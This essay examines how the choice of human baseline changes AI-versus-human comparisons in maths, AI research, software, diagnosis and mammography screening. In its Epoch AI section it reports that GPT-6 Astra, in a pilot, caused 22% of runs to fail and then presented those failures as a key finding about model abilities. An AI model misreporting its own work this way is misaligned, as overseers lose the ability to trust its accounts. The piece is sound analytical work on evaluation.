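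**FrontierMath** is a set of mathematics problems ranging in difficulty from advanced undergraduate level to a level that challenges Fields Medal winners. The research group Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 of the problems, with internet access. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but did not beat all the teams combined.

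The pooled score counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. This is more generous than a vote, because one team's correct answer counts even if the other seven are wrong. It also gives the humans eight attempts at each problem. A comparable score for the model would give it eight attempts too, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The choice of human baseline also matters for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, but essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some people. A model that solved 80% of the puzzles would therefore score well above the average for individual attempts but well below the combined result of everyone tested.

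Models have since passed both FrontierMath baselines. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, as 98%. The contest used different questions, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would easily beat the pooled teams' score of eight out of 23.

### The best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best expert attempt at each task as its baseline, a higher standard than the average expert's attempt. The test, released in October 2026, measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results. It has eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model.

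The person or model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, then writes and runs the code, so programming skill should matter little. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

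The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A second measure compares final scores, scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
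| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Only Opus 5.5 has intervals entirely above 1 in this table. Its lead looks much larger when measured in computing time than in the final result. That can happen when scores improve slowly towards the end of a run, because a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

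The comparison favours the experts in one respect, because it uses their best attempt but the model's average over six runs. If each of the 24 experts attempted one of the eight tasks, there were about three experts per task. The best of three equally skilled people would, on average, score about 0.85 standard deviations above their shared expected score through luck alone. Opus 5.5 still won, so its lead over a typical expert would probably be larger.

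But the best of about three people is not the best expert in the field, and the experts worked alone. TasteVal therefore does not show how a model would do against a team that shared its results. The strongest experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that, a useful habit that Fable 5.1 mostly lacked.

The experts also cost far more. Their average attempt cost $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. On equal budgets, the model could make about 32 attempts for each one by an expert.

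Jaffe and Sherburn also made four tasks harder by hiding the scoring method and the scores from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human baseline still came from experts who had seen their scores. Those experts might have slowed down too under the harder conditions, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would beat the model.

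### An employee's standard and a contractor's level

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The baseline is the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task to AI.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but cautioned that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the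 models' abilities. If a person had submitted any of the work in the test, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The November results cover newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Whether AI is good enough for that task therefore depends on whether the employer would otherwise have used a contractor or an employee.

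No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones that no model passes.

A standard also differs from a measured human score. Employees often revise their work after comments from colleagues, so an employee's first draft might fall short of 100% too. To measure a model's advantage over employees, Epoch would need to grade employees' first drafts against the same requirements. The standard may still be the more useful baseline for deciding whether to give a model a task, because it describes the quality Epoch needs.

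### Percentiles among educated adults

Because tests use so many different baselines, a ten-point lead can mean quite different things on different tests. Researchers made two proposals in 2026 for a common scale.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a large sample of people, demographically representative of adults who have completed upper secondary education (high school in the United States). It divides thinking into ten abilities, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. The people and the AI system would get the same tasks, instructions and tools.

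The resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system beats on each ability. A system below the median on even one ability has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

Comparing a system with a broad sample of people reveals little about how well it does expert work, because the sample contains very few experts. Most adults could only guess where a tumour is on a mammogram, so a system could beat 99% of them and still be far worse than a radiologist. If one adult in 10,000 has a particular skill, a sample of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including nobody with it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability, and they recommend also testing a system directly on the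 work it will do.

Most people would not meet this profile, because they would fall below the median on at least one of the ten abilities. A system that passes the median on all ten is therefore more consistently capable than a typical person. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

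### Scores based on the whole human population

Romero and colleagues propose using everyone in the world as the baseline. Since nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every question, they start with published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, based on the question, the success rate of the people who took the test, and descriptions of both populations.

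The estimates set the meaning of difficulty levels for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. If *p* is the share of people who would succeed, the level *L* is

*L* = −log_B(*p*), or equivalently *p* = B^(−*L*),

where B is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. With B = 10, one person in 100 succeeds at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. A model that can handle level 3 questions would then be doing something that one person in 1,000 can do, whichever test the questions came from.

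The original scales assumed a factor of 10 for every ability, but Romero and colleagues found that the factor varied widely. It was about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, the amount of material a task involves. At those rates, level 3 means roughly one person in 130 for knowledge but one in 33,000 for volume. For comprehension, the factor was close to 1, so questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. The scales therefore need adjusting before anyone uses them to compare a model's strengths.

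The weak point of the method is the language model's estimates. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by three to four percentage points on average, while the subgroup's unadjusted success rate was off by about seven.

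On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at between about 0.5 and 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment therefore ranked the questions on this more varied test less accurately than no adjustment.

Estimating results for the whole world is harder than either check. In those checks, each subgroup was part of the larger group whose results the model had to estimate, but much of humanity is unlike anyone in the original samples. The same problem of missing groups limits reweighting in breast screening. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the language models have Western biases, and found that errors grew with cultural distance.

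## How do time, tools and the choice of tasks change who wins?

A model can beat experts when both have two hours and lose to them when both have 32. The experts' score also depends on whether they already know the project and whether they are allowed to use their normal tools. Even when the model and the experts work under the same conditions, the comparison covers only the tasks in the test, which are usually easier to specify and grade than the rest of the experts' work.

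### Two hours or thirty-two

The best-known example of the effect of time comes from RE-Bench, a 2024 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. One is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new examples) without changing what the script does. Each solution gets a score on a continuous scale, so researchers can compare how well people and AI agents do with different amounts of time.

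Margondai and colleagues cite results from Stanford University's AI Index. The best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts with two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

The likely reason is that people start slowly and keep improving, while the agents of 2024 started fast and then stalled. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts at their tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Agents lose much less time this way. But in half of the 32 failed runs of OpenAI's o1 model that the researchers examined, the agent gave up early or submitted work without checking it.

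An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose an expert spends 90 minutes getting started and then gains 10 points an hour, while an agent gains 20 points in the first hour and its hourly gain halves each hour after that.

| Time budget | Expert | Agent | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 | 30 | +25 |
| 5.4 hours | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 65 | 40 | −25 |

The agent leads the expert by 25 points at two hours and trails by 25 points at eight hours. Yet the agent's score is six times the expert's at two hours, while the expert's is only 1.6 times the agent's at eight. A ratio such as "four times as high" can therefore exaggerate a lead when the lower score is close to zero.

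METR gave each person eight hours, so the 32-hour comparison must combine several attempts. People could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores, so the human baseline partly reflects people working with AI.

By late 2026, the human lead at long budgets had probably disappeared for tasks of this kind. In TasteVal, where each attempt gets 40 hours of computing, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts. For FrontierCS 2, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley deleted the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers. Agents then had five hours, without internet access, to write a better replacement. According to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026), Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

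The original researchers had presumably spent much longer than five hours on their code. But they may have stopped once it was good enough to publish, while the agents had a specific result to beat. Cutting off internet access also doesn't prevent a model from drawing on a paper that was in its training data.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) returns to the problem of speeding up a fine-tuning script, this time to measure how much more a newer model helps people than an older one. Researchers randomly assigned people to work for eight hours with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot has no baseline of people working without AI.

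### Whose hour is it?

METR's best-known measure uses human time in another way. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes people. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5, so a task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success. The model itself may finish much faster than a person would.

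In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

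These horizons depend on whose time is used to calculate them. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups of people on real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The maintainers knew the code well, while the contractors were skilled programmers who had never worked on it.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
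| Change the weights in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| Complete one half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

Even these ratios may understate the difference, because the contractor's work on the statistical routine still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. (On the third issue, the contractor worked on a slightly different version.)

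Three models from 2024 succeeded about as often as predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than predicted from the maintainers' times. The comments took a maintainer under five minutes, but no model completed them in about 30 runs. The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

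If maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, a one-hour horizon in contractor time is 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time, and a 40-hour work week is about two to eight hours.

That conversion is probably too harsh for long tasks. The ratios in the table vary more than threefold, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes, as if each contractor needed about 80 minutes to learn the project regardless of the task's length. That fixed addition would lengthen an eight-hour task by a sixth and a 40-hour one by about 3%. Four small issues are too few to confirm this pattern, and larger tasks may require more knowledge of the code. METR also designed most of its tasks to need little background, so familiarity should matter less for them than for these issues. Even so, a manager deciding whether a model can replace someone who has maintained the same code for years should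 not read the horizon as that person's hours.

Other choices about the human baseline also change the time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

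Kwa and colleagues also measured people's time horizon by the method they used for models. It was about 1.5 hours, shorter than o3's, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low, partly because the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a hard task and start another. Without that explanation, someone could use the same data to claim that o3 had already overtaken the experts.

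The trend in models' time horizons is more robust than the estimated length of those horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If maintainers were always 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, using maintainers' times instead would mean that models reach any given horizon about 8 to 15 months later at the current pace, but the pace would stay the same.

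The measured pace of growth can change, however, if the error in human times differs between easy and hard tasks. The horizons of 2024 models doubled about every 143 days on METR's tasks, but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software issues. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. These estimates were furthest below contractors' times on the easiest issues, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth look too fast.

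The same proportional increase in human task time can add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spend reading instructions may explain part of why difficulty rises so little at first, since it lengthens a short task without making it harder.

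### Physicians without search engines

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared a Microsoft system with 21 physicians who worked without their usual tools or colleagues. Both started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate language model had the full case and revealed only the findings they requested. In its most accurate setting, the system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for the physicians.

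The researchers banned search engines, language models and other online sources mainly because the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases were available online, so a search could have found the answer. They also wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves, and search engines sometimes show AI-written summaries. They acknowledge that physicians at work can search, open a textbook or ask a colleague.

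The first reason is a good one, but the rule removed much more than the leaked answers. Offline reference works, or a search tool that blocked the journal, would have solved the same problem while disadvantaging the physicians less.

An earlier test, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), suggests that search, one of the usual tools, adds little on its own. The test scored how appropriate clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses were, with and without help.

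| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 3.74 |
| Clinicians with search | 3.80 |
| Clinicians with the language model | 4.06 |
| Language model alone | 4.34 |

Search closed a tenth of the gap between the clinicians and the model, while access to the model closed about half. Nori and colleagues used a different measure, so these fractions can't simply be applied to their 66-point gap. But the ban on search probably explains only a small part of that gap.

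Teamwork and extra testing don't fully explain the gap either. The Microsoft system, which was compared with individual physicians, has one language model play five roles on a simulated panel, and its most accurate setting combines several panels. But o3 with a simple prompt still reached 78.6% accuracy. A cheaper setting of the system reached 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians.

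The choice of physicians may matter more. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and on average they spent under 12 minutes on each case. The best physician was right 41% of the time, about twice the group's average. Nori and colleagues say no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and ask whether a model should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. Neither of these tests gave physicians a specialist to consult.

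### Do equal restrictions make a comparison clean?

Defenders of closed-book tests can reply that both sides followed the same rules. If neither the physicians nor the model can search, the scores reflect each side's knowledge and reasoning, not the quality of a search engine. Such a test is also easier to repeat, because search results change from month to month.

Applying the same rule to both sides can still lower one side's score more than the other's. Physicians normally use reference works in their job, so a closed-book test takes away one of their usual tools. A language model without search still has whatever it learned from the medical literature in training. Suppose a model scores 60 and a physician 50 when neither may look anything up. If search adds 5 points to the model's score and 20 to the physician's, the physician wins by 70 to 65. If search instead adds more to the model's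 score than to the physician's, the closed-book test understates the model's advantage.

Giving experts and agents equal time has the same flaw. Two hours is a large share of the time an expert needs to understand a new engineering problem, but an agent can try many solutions in two hours.

A comparison under equal restrictions can show that a model outperforms the people tested under those restrictions. This supports claims about the model's knowledge and can also predict results where the restrictions are real, as for the clinicians in remote or under-resourced settings whom Nori and colleagues mention. It cannot show which side would do better in a hospital where specialists are available to consult, because nobody measured how much each side gains when the restrictions are lifted.

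### Which tasks get into a test

A benchmark's tasks are a small and rarely random sample of real work. Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which METR's original tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, so each needs an answer that a program can check. No task involves working with or competing against anyone else, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

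Testing a model only on tasks that a program can grade shifts the population of tasks, just as including too many women with negative biopsies shifts the population of patients in a mammography study. Suppose a program can grade 30% of an engineer's work, and a model beats engineers by 20 points on that part but trails them by 10 points on the rest. Its advantage over the whole job is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 point. A benchmark made only of gradable tasks would show +20, and no reweighting could correct it, because the benchmark contains none of the other work.

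Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as novelty and limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on both kinds, so selecting less messy tasks seems to have inflated the models' level of performance more than their rate of improvement.

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring task compares models with a human baseline, while the design task, like Epoch AI's test of real work, compares them with a standard.

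The choice of tasks can also put models at a disadvantage. Kwa and colleagues point out that some benchmark makers deliberately keep the questions that current models get wrong.

Nori and colleagues used cases that the journal had chosen because they were difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

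*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with five AI systems in primary care. On a scale from 0 to 100, physicians scored 66.9 for their choice of diagnostic tests, and the systems scored between 72.1 and 90.3. For initial treatment, physicians scored 61.2 and the systems between 62.9 and 86.6. Graders rated 20.7% of the physicians' cases poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for the best system. Models can therefore lead on more ordinary cases too, although the lowest-scoring system was less than two points ahead of physicians on treatment.

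### Code that works but that nobody would merge

The gaps in automatic grading are clearest in software. Many coding benchmarks count a change as correct if it passes a set of tests. A project's maintainers also check that the change is readable, stays within its purpose and follows the project's conventions before they accept it into the code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes METR's finding that models with high benchmark scores often write changes that maintainers would reject. Even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents, from 2024 and 2025, had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

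FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes by the maintainers' standard. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided which faults would block a merge. A change with any such fault scores zero, and other changes earn points for quality.

Lu and colleagues describe a task that required a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the solution failed because if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

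The reference solutions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The tasks also put more weight on requirements that the instructions leave unstated, such as checking for the same bug elsewhere when the instructions mention it in one place.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
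| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The new tasks and stricter criteria lowered every score, but some much more than others. Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. The choice of tasks can therefore change the gap between two models as much as the gap between a model and people.

The table has no human row, and it would be wrong to assume a human score of 100%. When maintainers in METR's experiments reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68% of them. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found faults in the original. Some human changes that maintainers once accepted might therefore fail the benchmark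 too.

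## Which baseline should a comparison use?

A comparison should use as its baseline whatever the decision would replace. A screening service that wants to replace its second reader with software needs to know how its final decisions would change, and comparing the software with one radiologist doesn't measure that. There are good arguments for at least four baselines, depending on the decision.

### The case for each baseline

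A typical single expert is the most even match for a model because each gives one opinion, which is roughly why Kelly and colleagues made the first reader their main comparison. A single expert is also easier to compare across places than a joint decision. In the two London services that Warren and colleagues studied, the human readers sent 3.9% of cases to arbitration at one and 11.3% at the other, so "consensus" meant a different process in each. A single expert reflects actual practice in countries with single reading, but not where double reading is the rule, because no woman's result there depends on the first reader alone.

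The process now in use is the baseline that matters to patients, because they receive its final decision. It also handles cases that a comparison between readers leaves out. Google's system could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women in the London sample, mostly because the women had implants or a nonstandard set of images, and a real service still has to read those mammograms.

Beating current practice proves little if that practice is poor, as it was among the American readers in Google's 2020 study. Current practice may also be short of staff. The UK has an estimated 30% shortage of clinical radiologists, forecast to reach 40% by 2028 (Warren et al.). Where images wait weeks for a reader, the realistic alternative to AI is a late reading, so the baseline should include the delay.

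The best available human performance matters as a baseline to anyone who could spend the money on people instead. A programme might pair its readers better, train them more or add a third opinion. If one of those options beats the software at the same cost, the software's lead over the current service is no reason to buy it. However, this baseline is hard to identify. It can also leave patients with a worse service if a programme rejects useful software because an ideal panel would do better, and then never sets up the panel.

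The last candidate baseline is people and AI working together. Hospitals rarely choose between a person and a machine. The University of Warwick's *EDITH*, a summary of the British screening trial, describes the aim as testing whether NHS experts do better with AI than without it. Once radiologists have the software, a fully automatic service has to beat radiologists who use it. A model can outscore unaided experts and still do worse than the same experts using it, as mixed groups of physicians and models showed on written medical cases.

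But that baseline is hard to measure well. The score depends on how the screen presents the model's output, how much training people get and how much they trust the model, and it can change with each new version.

### Three decisions

| Decision | Main baseline | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one of two readers | The same service with both human readers | Final decisions after arbitration, and staff time |
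| Replace a whole service | The service's final decisions, and the same staff using AI | Results for everyone who attends, including people whose images the software can't read |
| Judge whether a capability exceeds what any human could do | The best people in the best known arrangement, with their tools and enough time | Whether the lead survives more people, more time and an equal number of attempts |

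A model doesn't have to outperform a single expert to replace one reader on a team, and outperforming one doesn't guarantee that the replacement will help. In the Danish archive, Transpara found fewer cancers than the first reader, yet a simulated team with Transpara in that reader's place did as well as the human team. In London, Google's system found more cancers than either reader, but the service hardly improved.

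Replacing a whole service with AI is a much bigger step, and few studies address it directly. Even in Stockholm, where the AI "alone" nearly matched two radiologists, people decided which of its flags to follow up. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a German study, PRAIM, that estimated the effect of automating part of the reading. Its software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If nobody had read those, the service would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, and its estimated detection rate would still have been 17% above that of radiologists without AI. Radiologists would still have read the other 43%, so this is evidence for automating the easy cases but not for replacing radiologists entirely.

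Claims about what any human could do need the strongest available baseline. The pooled results of eight teams are a better test than an average team's result, provided that the model also gets eight attempts. A problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades is better still, because the baseline is then the whole field's record and researchers don't have to recruit participants. Even that record shows only what people have done so far, and a little-known problem may have stayed open because few people tried it.

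When a safety team wants to know whether a model could help a novice cause harm, the baseline is a similar novice without the model. The best human score is mostly irrelevant to that question.

### Why a better reader may not improve the service

A new reader's score doesn't by itself determine the service's result, because the other reader may have already found the same cancers, and the arbitrators may reject the ones that only the new reader flags.

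Suppose a first reader finds 70 of 100 cancers. A second radiologist also finds 70, including 12 that the first reader missed, and the arbitrators uphold 10 of those 12. An AI system used as the second reader instead finds 75, including 9 that the first reader missed, and the arbitrators uphold 4 of those 9. If the arbitrators keep every cancer the first reader found, the service finds 80 cancers with the radiologist and 74 with the AI. Although the AI alone finds five more cancers than the radiologist, the service finds six fewer when the AI is the second reader.

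In London, overlap was not the problem. The following counts, calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues published, show where the lead went.

| | Flagged by either member | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Human team, cancers found at screening (352) | 352 | 326 |
| Team with AI, cancers found at screening (352) | 349 | 325 |
| Human team, cancers found later (371) | 51 | 21 |
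| Team with AI, cancers found later (371) | 124 | 31 |

Before arbitration, the team with AI was ahead of the human team by 70 cancers, but arbitration cut its lead to nine. The initial lead consisted entirely of cancers that doctors diagnosed later. The arbitrators upheld only a quarter of the AI team's flags on those cancers, compared with about 40% of the human team's.

Kelly and colleagues had simulated the same replacement at five services, leaving out arbitration, and estimated that detection would rise by 18% to 20%. With real arbitrators at two services, detection rose by about 2.5%, which could be due to chance.

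It would be wrong to blame the arbitrators for all of this. They overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, but they also overruled it on 2,307 healthy women, or about 25 for every cancer. Experts had recorded the position of the tumour in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the system had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the mark they saw. In 44 it had marked the tumour correctly, though 20 of these images also carried stray marks. (The other four women had two or more tumours, and the system had found only one.)

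Earlier mammograms probably also played a part. About three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI team. A radiologist who can see that a mark hasn't changed in three years has a reason to dismiss it, but Google's system doesn't use earlier images. In a survey after the experiment, 12 of the 21 readers who responded said the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications.

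Warren and colleagues suggest giving the model earlier images, reducing the number of false marks and showing the model's confidence in each mark. Another option is to send cases with very high scores straight to recall. Each change would affect how much patients benefit from the model's advantage, perhaps without altering its standalone score.

The saving in work is also smaller once arbitration is counted. Replacing the second reader cut the number of readings by 46% but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the service that had arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% and 44% at the two services, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five readings. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a saving nearer one third,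 close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues estimated. Either saving would matter to a service with too few readers, although arbitration usually needs the most experienced ones.

### What the service comparisons found

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pools 13 studies that used AI within a screening service, covering about a million examinations. The table gives the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

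| How the service used AI | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| As one of the two readers | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| To sort cases before people read them | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| To mark images for the radiologists | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | No clear change |
| All 13 studies | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

The two kinds of study gave different results, although the overall result looks like a tie. Nine of the 13 studies were simulations on old records, and in six of those the arrangement with AI detected fewer cancers than the original service. In the other four studies, services used the AI on women as they attended screening, and all four detected more cancers.

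Verification bias probably explains some of that contrast, because nobody followed up the AI's flags in the old records. Two of the live studies are also limited because they compared different women before and after the software arrived. The pooled 1.01 is therefore fair evidence that adding AI does not cause many more cancers to be missed, but it is poor evidence of how many more are found. The search also ended in January 2024, too early to include the final results from Sweden or the German and London studies.

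Pooling studies can also hide the baseline. Two of the 13 studies came from American programmes with a single reader. A newer review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined three prospective studies and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using it because the studies had addressed different questions. One of them, Korea's AI-STREAM, compared one reader with AI to one reader without it. The detection rate rose with AI from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, but this is weak evidence of what AI would add in a country where two people already read every image.

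Sweden's MASAI trial is the strongest single study because it randomly assigned women to software-supported reading or standard double reading, which is the right baseline for Sweden. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks only on examinations scored 8 or higher.

Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Screening with AI detected about 74 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93), and chance could explain that difference. Lund University also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, but that figure is even less certain because it is based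 on only some of these cases.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the extra detections were a real benefit and not overdiagnosis, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some overdiagnosed cancers would look the same. MASAI provides stronger evidence that the Swedish service kept its standard with much less reading. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI support.

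PRAIM was larger, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, but it was not randomized. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to open the software. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
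| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment accounts for which radiologists read the images and how suspicious the software rated them. The headline result depends heavily on this adjustment, which more than doubles the lead in detection and changes the difference in recalls from six more to one fewer. When the researchers tested the method on a placebo comparison, where the true effect was zero, they got a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%. They also got similar results with several other adjustments.

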